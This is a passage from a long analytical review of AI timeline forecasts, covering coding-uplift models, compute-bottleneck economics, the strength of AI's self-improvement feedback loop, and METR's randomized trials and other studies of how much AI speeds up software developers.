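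The full model also assumes that AI eventually masters every coding task, on the grounds that it is unrealistic to expect people to stay better at some of them forever. This assumption matters a great deal because, as a reader of the August post objected, a large uplift with people still at work does not show that AI could do without them. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 95% of the old work instantly and people did the remaining 5%, uplift would be 20, yet the company would still need its engineers. The assumption seems reasonable in the long run, but it leaves open how long AI will take to master the last few percent.

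Kokotajlo, Lifland and the third author, Brendan Halstead, also disagree about how far to trust the result. Kokotajlo mostly adopts the model's date for the Automated Coder. Lifland chooses a later one because the model may contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data could slow progress more than it does in the model. He made a similar correction to the group's first model and now thinks his later date was closer to the truth. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly because AI might become more skilled without becoming more trustworthy. People would then have to keep checking its work, and uplift would grow more slowly.

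They also differ on the later stages. On the model's scale for how quickly research taste improves, Lifland uses 2.3, Halstead about 2.7 and Kokotajlo 3.

The group also extrapolated from revenue and from task length, and got similar dates for the Automated Coder. This makes Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that fit their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

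### What Anthropic's forecast would have required

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The company meant AI that at least matches Nobel laureates in most disciplines and can carry out long tasks on its own. It gave almost no predictions for the time in between, apart from its chief executive's forecasts about the share of code that AI would write.

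In November 2025, Greenblatt supplied the missing steps in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He assumed that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027 without any sudden breakthrough, and worked backwards. He compressed the *AI 2027* timeline to about 60% of its length because the real world was about four months behind the scenario and Anthropic's date was six months earlier than the scenario's.

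| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI usually manages at the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | Tasks of about an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Tasks of a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 | Tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Not given | All research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not given | All of AI research |

A speedup of 5 here means that AI is worth as much to the company as having its engineers do everything, including meetings, five times faster. This is close to coding uplift, so the uplift model's arithmetic roughly applies. The extra output grows from 0.3 to 4 in eleven months, doubling about every three months. Greenblatt himself expected a speedup of only 1.75 by the end of 2026. From the same starting point, that implies a doubling time of about eleven months, more than twice as long as the one Kokotajlo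 later chose.

Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was that existing trends in the length of tasks AI can complete pointed to a much later date. He also doubted that faster engineering could make up the difference, because making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. He argued that forecasts of an early acceleration in AI research require a very large speedup very soon.

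Unusually, he also wrote down how he would respond to the evidence. If AI sped up engineers at least threefold by June 2026 and usually completed tasks of several weeks, he would raise his 6% to about 15%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. His median for powerful AI would then be the start of 2031. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move towards slightly later dates, and he thought Anthropic should change its forecast much more and admit its mistake.

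These commitments come close to what a useful test requires, since they specify sizes, dates and consequences in advance. However, Greenblatt warned that it might be hard to establish how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. He later moved to much shorter timelines in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, raising his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. There he stressed AI's performance on very large software tasks whose results are easy to check.

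## What speedup is compatible with a long timeline?

Few forecasters with long timelines have published anything like the dated multipliers of *AI 2027*. What speedup they should expect depends on why they think AGI is far off, and they have three main reasons:

- On the unreliability view, AI keeps failing at real work, so even coding uplift stays small.
- On the bottleneck view, AI makes engineers far more productive, but a shortage of experiments, computing power or research taste holds progress back.
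- On the breadth view, AI research itself speeds up, yet AI that can do most jobs is still decades away. The obstacles are data, robotics, slow adoption and tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people pick up on the job and rarely write down.

Some people combine these views. Ege Erdil, who has written several essays defending long timelines, argues both that the need to run experiments limits progress and that AI may run short of good data.

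A few sceptics have stated a probability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an August 2025 METR survey about effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Experts gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8%.

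### AI that stays unreliable

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a well-known critic of claims that AI is about to overtake people. In July 2026, after several chief executives spoke of a "singularity", he replied in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that "we just are not actually there yet". Part of his evidence is what he calls the Klarna Effect, in which employers boast of replacing staff with AI and later quietly hire people again. He quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which some executives give AI's costs and limitations as a reason for hiring.

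This is reasonable evidence that AI disappoints in many offices, but it has little bearing on AI research. Software engineers can test code within minutes, whereas a bad answer to a customer may go unnoticed for weeks. AI companies also have more skill and motivation than most employers to make the tools work.

One of Epoch AI's interviewees gave an upper bound of 20–50% in 2024, which would fit the unreliability view. If coding uplift is 1.5, coding takes half of researchers' time, and computing power matters as much as labour, then research labour uplift is 1.2 and the progress multiplier is only 1.1.

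The unreliability view is the easiest of the three to refute, since that would take only a well-measured coding uplift of 3 or 4. Its holders could reply that code is a special case because it is easy to check, but they would then in effect be adopting the breadth view.

### Labour without chips

Epoch AI argues that if labour and experiments are complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other, "any software-driven acceleration could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute" (quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). Erdil adds that the major advances in AI algorithms so far took a great deal of experimentation, and that the supply of chips and electricity limits experimentation.

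Economists express such a bottleneck with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for research effort F:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 - γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ - 1)/σ

K is the computing power available for research, L is the combined labour of people and AI, and γ is the weight of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing per worker. When σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 - γ).

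The table shows research effort relative to its starting level when labour grows and computing power stays fixed. Labour and computing power each have a weight of one half.

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, the speedup has a limit, however much labour is added. At σ = 0.5, the formula matches Amdahl's law with half of the work not sped up. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips.

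If AI only doubles research labour (first column), the progress multipliers in the four cases differ by about a tenth. That is too little for anyone to measure, which is why the dispute has lasted. At a labour uplift of 2.5, Kwa's overall guess for Anthropic, the multipliers still range only from 1.4 to 1.7. With ten times the labour, the highest is more than double the lowest, so a company that could measure both its research labour uplift and its progress multiplier would learn a good deal about σ.

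### Why the elasticity decides whether growth runs away

Whitfill and Wu then ask what happens once AI can fully replace human researchers. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and these researchers improve the algorithms further. If A is the quality of the algorithms, it improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. With computing power fixed, the condition for explosive growth depends on σ:

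- If σ is below 1, φ must exceed 1.
- If σ equals 1, φ + (1 - γ)λ must exceed 1.
- If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1.

Suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 0.9 and γ is 0.5. Growth then explodes if σ is above 1 and slows down otherwise. When AI does all the labour and algorithms are 100 times better than at the start, their percentage growth rate is 2.2 times its initial value if σ is 2, and less than a fifth of it if σ is 0.5.

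Whitfill and Wu think it fairly implausible that φ exceeds 1, because then a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI. So if σ is below 1, they do not expect software alone to produce an explosion.

### Two estimates that disagree

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to staff.

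The first model gave a σ of 2.58, which makes computing and labour good substitutes. The second gave -0.10. σ cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The models differ in what they treat as the input. The first counts raw computing power. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, yet wages became a smaller share of costs. Companies must therefore have bought enough additional computing power to raise its share of spending, as one expects when computing power and labor are substitutes.

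The second model counts experiments close in size to the company's largest AI models, which grew. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the largest AI model needs a hundred times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs ten times more. Under this model, companies spent a rising share of their money on experiments while these became more expensive relative to staff, as they would if they could not replace experiments with labour.

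Neither result deserves much trust. If the first model were right, accounting for the size of the largest AI models should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The second result relies on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training, every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed.

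Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The definitions may differ, and a wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates of σ if the ratio stays constant, but if it changed a lot between 2014 and 2024, both estimates could be wrong. For now, the data are compatible with either side of the argument.

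### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, had answered the bottleneck argument some months before these estimates appeared. One of his replies applies to the second model. Over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of near-full-size experiments anyone could run fell sharply. If such experiments were indispensable, algorithmic progress should have slowed. A growing workforce could have compensated only if labour can replace these experiments, as Davidson believes it can.

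He also objects to borrowing σ from other industries. Epoch AI had used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies that AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today without more chips. Davidson finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible because he expects much the same savings as Kokotajlo and Lifland, such as smaller experiments. A washing machine factory has few such savings available. The industrial estimates also come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers but not of cleverer or faster ones.

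His own guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1. If so, scarce chips would hardly matter at first but might matter a lot later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

Davidson's minimum of 10 is based mostly on his intuition and on conversations with researchers. The ceiling is also sensitive to the weights. At Epoch AI's elasticity, giving computing power a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5 raises the ceiling from 6 to 20. Even a ceiling of 6 is compatible with a short timeline, since a fourfold speedup is enough to shorten 20 years to five. AGI stays decades away only if the ceiling is very low or the gains fade.

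### Why early gains may fade

Cunningham and colleagues describe how an acceleration could turn out to be only a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times more efficient, training still needs 50.5% of the original computing power, so overall efficiency does not quite double. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, low-level chip code that already runs at 50% efficiency can only become twice as fast.

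Some algorithms improve results only in very large models. The paper considers an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithmic quality to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until the company also increases training compute.

Research taste could be a bottleneck even if chips were plentiful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. In the paper, a 1% advance in technology shrinks the share of such tasks by μ%. By Amdahl's law, halving this share doubles the maximum speedup from AI. People who think AI will be slow to acquire research taste in effect expect μ to be small.

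All of these arguments are compatible with a large coding uplift, and some are compatible with a high progress multiplier for a year or two. A brief acceleration would therefore be weaker evidence against the bottleneck view than a sustained one.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham and colleagues try to combine all this in one condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, where AI's help is enough to make AI capabilities accelerate without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1.

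1. The first is the return to research: the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the authors use 1.
2. The second is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Almost no direct evidence exists for this quantity.
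3. The third is how much capability rises when algorithms improve. They estimate that efficiency has to grow about 2.7-fold for a gain of 6.5 ECI points.

The condition becomes 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, where x is the proportional rise in research effort per ECI point. So x must be more than about 0.15, which means one more point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by about 15%.

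The paper compares this with a rough estimate of the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers was not clearly above zero. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over the 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which makes the loop a little over half as strong as it would need to be. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high. A twofold uplift would mean about 4% per point and little more than a quarter of the required strength.

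The paper acknowledges that its conclusion is fragile. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the paper also cites an estimate of a tenfold rise. That estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, which a gain of 9% would exceed. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the paper assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

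An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If uplift rose from 2 to 4 over the last four points, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, enough to cross the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising. In a note on the paper, co-authors Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR (2026) write that the evidence for a bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

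### Naam's factor of five to ten

Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September 2026, he writes that the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, which summarises the debate, his reasons are that AI can automate only short stretches of research, that each gain in capability brings a smaller speedup than the last, that further acceleration would take exponentially more chips and money, and that there is no sign yet that progress has sped up.

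In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, a loop five to ten times too weak would mean that research effort had risen only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over those 16 ECI points. That is plausible, because a research labour uplift of 2.5 raises research effort about 1.6-fold if computing power counts for half. Naam's figure is hard to reconcile with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but it fits Kwa's more cautious estimates.

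A loop that cannot sustain itself still speeds up progress. Suppose each gain from new chips and staff leads to a further gain half as large, which leads to another half as large again. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on is 2, so progress settles at twice the pace it would have without the loop. If the loop has only a fifth or a tenth of the strength it needs to sustain itself, the multiplier is 1.25 or 1.11. It can be higher for a while, before the easier ideas run out, so a multiplier of 2 would contradict Naam's figure if it lasted for years but not if it lasted for a few months.

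Naam's critics mainly dispute his claim that progress has not accelerated, and METR's findings at Anthropic, published after his post, are the most direct evidence against that claim. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who are also sceptical of an explosion, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has become more expensive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from nearly useless to extraordinary within a few years, and that AI's ability to improve itself could make a similar jump. Naam himself says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

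Researchers have long disagreed about whether the loop could sustain itself after full automation. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) think the evidence suggests that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that the most extreme kind of explosion, in which capability approaches infinity by a fixed date, is harder to reach than economic models imply. It requires the time for each pass through the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every new model took at least a month to train and test, capability could still grow faster than exponentially, but it could not become infinite by any date.

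None of this establishes a long timeline. Naam expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, and a company can reach AGI without an explosion if its chips, staff and data keep growing. But if the feedback loop is weak, the date depends heavily on how long that growth lasts. Cunningham and colleagues note that shortages of power or capital could slow the growth, as could politics. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

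### Fast AI research, slow everything else

The breadth view allows for a strong feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which make it useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI could therefore improve quickly at work that a computer can check, such as optimising code or proving theorems, while improving slowly at work that is messy or short of data. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

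*What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, an essay from July 2026, describes a similar contrast, with AI solving open problems in mathematics while employment in long-distance trucking was slightly higher than ten years before. The essay treats AGI as already here, yet finds that "the world remains much the same". One explanation it discusses is that governance and other frictions slow AI's economic effects.

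Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Arjun Ramani, one of the paper's authors, has argued elsewhere that the slowest essential sectors, such as housing and energy, limit growth in the whole economy.

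How far these obstacles delay AGI depends on the definition. If AGI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, the limits of robotics and the caution of employers don't directly delay it, because a system may be able to do work that nobody gives it. They matter much more on Newman's definition, which covers nearly the whole economy. Some forecasts that look long may therefore combine a short timeline for AGI in the cognitive sense with a long one for its effects.

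Missing data and tacit knowledge could delay AGI on either definition. If AI can learn a job only by doing it, with real customers and real consequences, a company cannot speed up that learning by improving its algorithms alone. Slow adoption would then add to the delay, since AI would gain experience only as fast as people let it work. Patel has argued that an intelligence explosion would require AI to be widely used, so a person can expect a jump in AI research and still think other skills will take longer.

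The main counterargument is that narrow progress may lead to broader progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI built to raise benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples or keep learning on the job. Either would remove much of the data problem. But even a precise measurement of today's speedup could not show how likely such a discovery is.

### What a large speedup would count against

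A large coding uplift is evidence against the unreliability view, but it is only very weak evidence against the others. Only a high progress multiplier that lasts would count against the bottleneck view, and the breadth view is compatible with both results.

Invented probabilities show how much this matters for a likelihood ratio. Suppose long-timeline forecasters are divided equally among the three views.

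| | Coding uplift reaches 4 | AI progress runs at twice the unaided pace for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability view | 5% | 2% |
| Bottleneck view | 70% | 10% |
| Breadth view | 70% | 50% |
| Average for long timelines | 48% | 21% |
| Short timelines | 80% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Someone who began with even odds would move to 62% for short timelines after seeing the coding uplift, or to 74% after seeing the sustained multiplier. The likelihood ratio for the multiplier depends on why people expect long timelines. It would be 30, which is nearly decisive, if they all held the unreliability view, but only 1.2, which is almost no evidence, if they all held the breadth view.

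Two years of doubled progress would also change which long timelines remain credible. In this example, the breadth view would come to account for about 81% of the remaining probability of a long timeline, up from a third. Further measurements of the speedup would then do little to settle the disagreement, and evidence about how well AI learns unfamiliar jobs would matter more.

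## What have trials with software developers shown?

METR has run two trials to test how AI affects the speed of open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether the developer could use AI. It told participants that it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research and start a feedback loop.

Earlier trials had mostly used artificial tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers built a simple web server as fast as they could, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Those with Copilot were 56% faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues object that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of AI training data. For METR's trial, they asked developers to do their own work instead.

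### The first trial

Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They also estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not appear more productive by writing longer code or dividing the work into smaller pieces.

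On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported how long each task took, including corrections after a colleague's review, and usually recorded their screens.

Becker and colleagues estimated AI's effect with the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

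where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The forecast corrects for differences in difficulty that arose by chance, and the change in time is e^β - 1. This came to 19% more time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more. A task that would have taken two hours took about 2 hours 23 minutes. Almost everyone had expected the opposite.

| | Change in time with AI | Task speedup |
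|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | -39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | -38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | -24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | -20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

Even after many hours with the tools, the developers wrongly believed that AI had sped them up overall, though they had some sense of where it was useful. The less time they expected AI to save on a task, the more it slowed them down, and it did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time.

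### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and may have used it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI does worse in such code.
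- AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and with AI allowed they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.
- AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as which odd line of code an old version still needs.

They found evidence against six others, including cheating and the use of outdated models, and could not settle the remaining ten. With only 16 developers, the comparisons between groups are suggestive at best.

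Lack of practice is one possible explanation for the slowdown, though it remains unsettled. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a blog post named after the paper, Willison suspects that AI tools take longer to learn than people expect and that the trial tested developers who were still learning them. He noted that the only developer reported to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had worked faster with AI. But a second developer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. With both developers counted, the gain among experienced users falls from about 25% to roughly zero.

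Nate Rush, one of the paper's lead authors, replied to Willison that some earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more practice than the developers in this trial. He added that long reliance on AI might make developers worse at working without it. A trial would then show a larger speedup even though AI had not become more useful.

Becker and colleagues caution against concluding that AI fails to speed up most developers, or that it would still slow down these same developers a year later. They thought AI might well greatly speed up work on small new projects. A quarter of the participants worked faster with AI, and 69% of all participants kept using Cursor after the trial. Some found it made work less tiring, so people may keep using AI for reasons other than speed.

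### The second trial

In August 2025, METR started a larger trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. The new participants came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), a task speedup of 1.22. The new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more), a task speedup of 1.04. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out that AI made no difference.

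METR considers the data unreliable because of selection effects, meaning that the developers who took part and the tasks they submitted were not representative. More developers than before declined to take part, even for pay, because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

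An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and about 19 with AI, so AI doubles the developer's speed. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial shows a speedup of only 1.05. Even with all ten tasks, METR's method would show only about 1.3, because it gives short and long tasks equal weight. But the doubling overstates the gain if the developer would never have spent 20 hours on the tenth task without AI.

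There were other problems. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Other developers ran an AI agent on one task while working on something else, and found it hard to say how long each had taken.

The refusals to work without AI are better evidence that developers like AI and believe in it than that it saves them time. METR thinks developers refused mainly because they expect more from AI, though it acknowledges that the lower pay probably contributed. But the developers in the first trial also expected a speedup, and most kept using their AI tool after it had slowed them down.

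METR concludes that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates are likely to be too low. It does not say how large the true speedup is, and calls its data "only very weak evidence" on that point. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". That is a reasonable guess because the estimates are probably biased downward, but the intervals alone don't establish it. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, objects to claims that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, a figure that comes from only ten people and that METR does not trust.

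### Differences between tasks and developers

If the missing tasks and people are the ones AI helps most, there should be signs of large differences in how much it helps those that remain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for such differences in the published data. AI reduced task time by 6% over the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The estimated reduction for the developer who gained most was 25%.

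TFD then made a rough correction for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the best cases in the data. This gave a time saving of about 20%, or a task speedup of 1.25. TFD chose values that favour a large speedup and does not present any of these numbers as a best guess.

The correction could still be too small, because it assumes that the missing tasks are like the submitted tasks that AI sped up most. A task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two is far outside that range. So the reanalysis shows that moderate selection would not turn METR's result into a large speedup, but it does not rule out severe selection.

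### Felt and measured speed

Because developers increasingly refuse to work without AI, one alternative to a trial is to ask them how much it helps. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said that AI made their work three times faster. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR prefers to ask about value because it is closer to what matters for AI research, which is how much more each employee contributes to progress.

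Respondents also estimated the gain in value at other dates, with a median of 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and an expected 2.5 for March 2027. The first trial was under way in March 2025. Its developers believed that AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they worked at 0.84 times their usual speed, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, their true speedup would be 2 rather than 3.

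However, there is little reason to expect the factor to be the same. It comes from 16 people using older tools, and METR knows of no other study comparing felt and measured speed in the same people on the same measure. People may have become better judges of their own speed since then, or the gap may have widened as they took on work they would not have done without AI.

The survey has its own selection problem, since only about 2% of people responded to METR's emails. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

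### Counting output instead

Researchers can also avoid the refusals by observing what developers produce as they take up AI, since nobody has to give up a tool. But developers choose when to start using AI, so other changes in their work can look like its effects.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers' average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

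Some of that increase would have happened without AI. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. This reduced the estimate to 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain grew with use. But busy developers also use AI more, so heavier use may partly be a result of higher output. Two methods designed for cases where people adopt a tool at different times gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate a gain that grows with use.

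When a company announces a target, employees may find ways to reach it without doing more work. Here the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. This doesn't show that the code was worth more, because AI tends to write longer code.

The company also relied more on AI to review code. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, even though each reviewer's load doubled. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mild evidence that quality held up.

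The company paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged experiments, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for ordinary firms. Even so, the company took ten months to come close to the goal of doubling pull requests.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives the estimated output of developers who used all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), relative to using none.

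| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Counting commits would give a rise of 180%, while counting releases would give 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, which makes the two strong complements. With that elasticity and equal weights in the production function from the previous section, unlimited code would raise output by at most a factor of 1.26 if human effort stayed the same.

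The number of new apps on four app marketplaces rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months after launch did not. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or users need time to find the good ones.

These results make it risky to infer a speedup from the amount of code. But the drop may be a different size at an AI company. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, and a researcher who writes code for an experiment does not need to release it or find customers. AI research has different human steps, such as deciding which experiment to run and interpreting the result, and these could cause a smaller or larger drop.

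### From open source to an AI company

Sceptics of AI's usefulness found support in the 2025 result. Fortune presented it as a challenge to the claim that AI makes workplaces more efficient. It also fits the view that AGI is far off because AI fails at real work, and Becker and colleagues took it as some evidence that AI is less capable in practice than benchmarks suggest. Forecasters with short timelines treat it as a measurement of old tools. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, takes the lower of the second trial's two speedups, 1.04, as something like a lower bound on how much AI currently speeds up coding.

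The first trial provided almost no evidence on whether timelines are short or long. If the extra output from AI doubles every five months and coding uplift was 2 in August 2026, as Kokotajlo estimated, then uplift in April 2025 was only about 1.1. Someone with a long timeline would have expected uplift between 1 and 1.1. The trial's confidence interval for the task speedup, 0.72 to 0.98, is more than twice as wide as the gap between these predictions and lies below both. The slowdown was surprising on both views, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A forecaster who had expected a large speedup by early 2025 should have changed their mind, but a short timeline did not require a large speedup by then.

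An AI company's engineers might also gain more than these developers. They can often use new models before the public can, and their employer has an interest in paying for heavy use. Much of their code is probably new, written for a particular experiment rather than for a project with ten years of history. In He and colleagues' study, AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference, but it is in the direction that METR's first trial would suggest.

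Kwa's estimate that coding agents alone more than double the output of Anthropic's researchers does not contradict METR's measured speedup of 1.04 among open-source volunteers. The two figures concern different people and different code, and METR measured a task speedup while Kwa estimated a research labour uplift.

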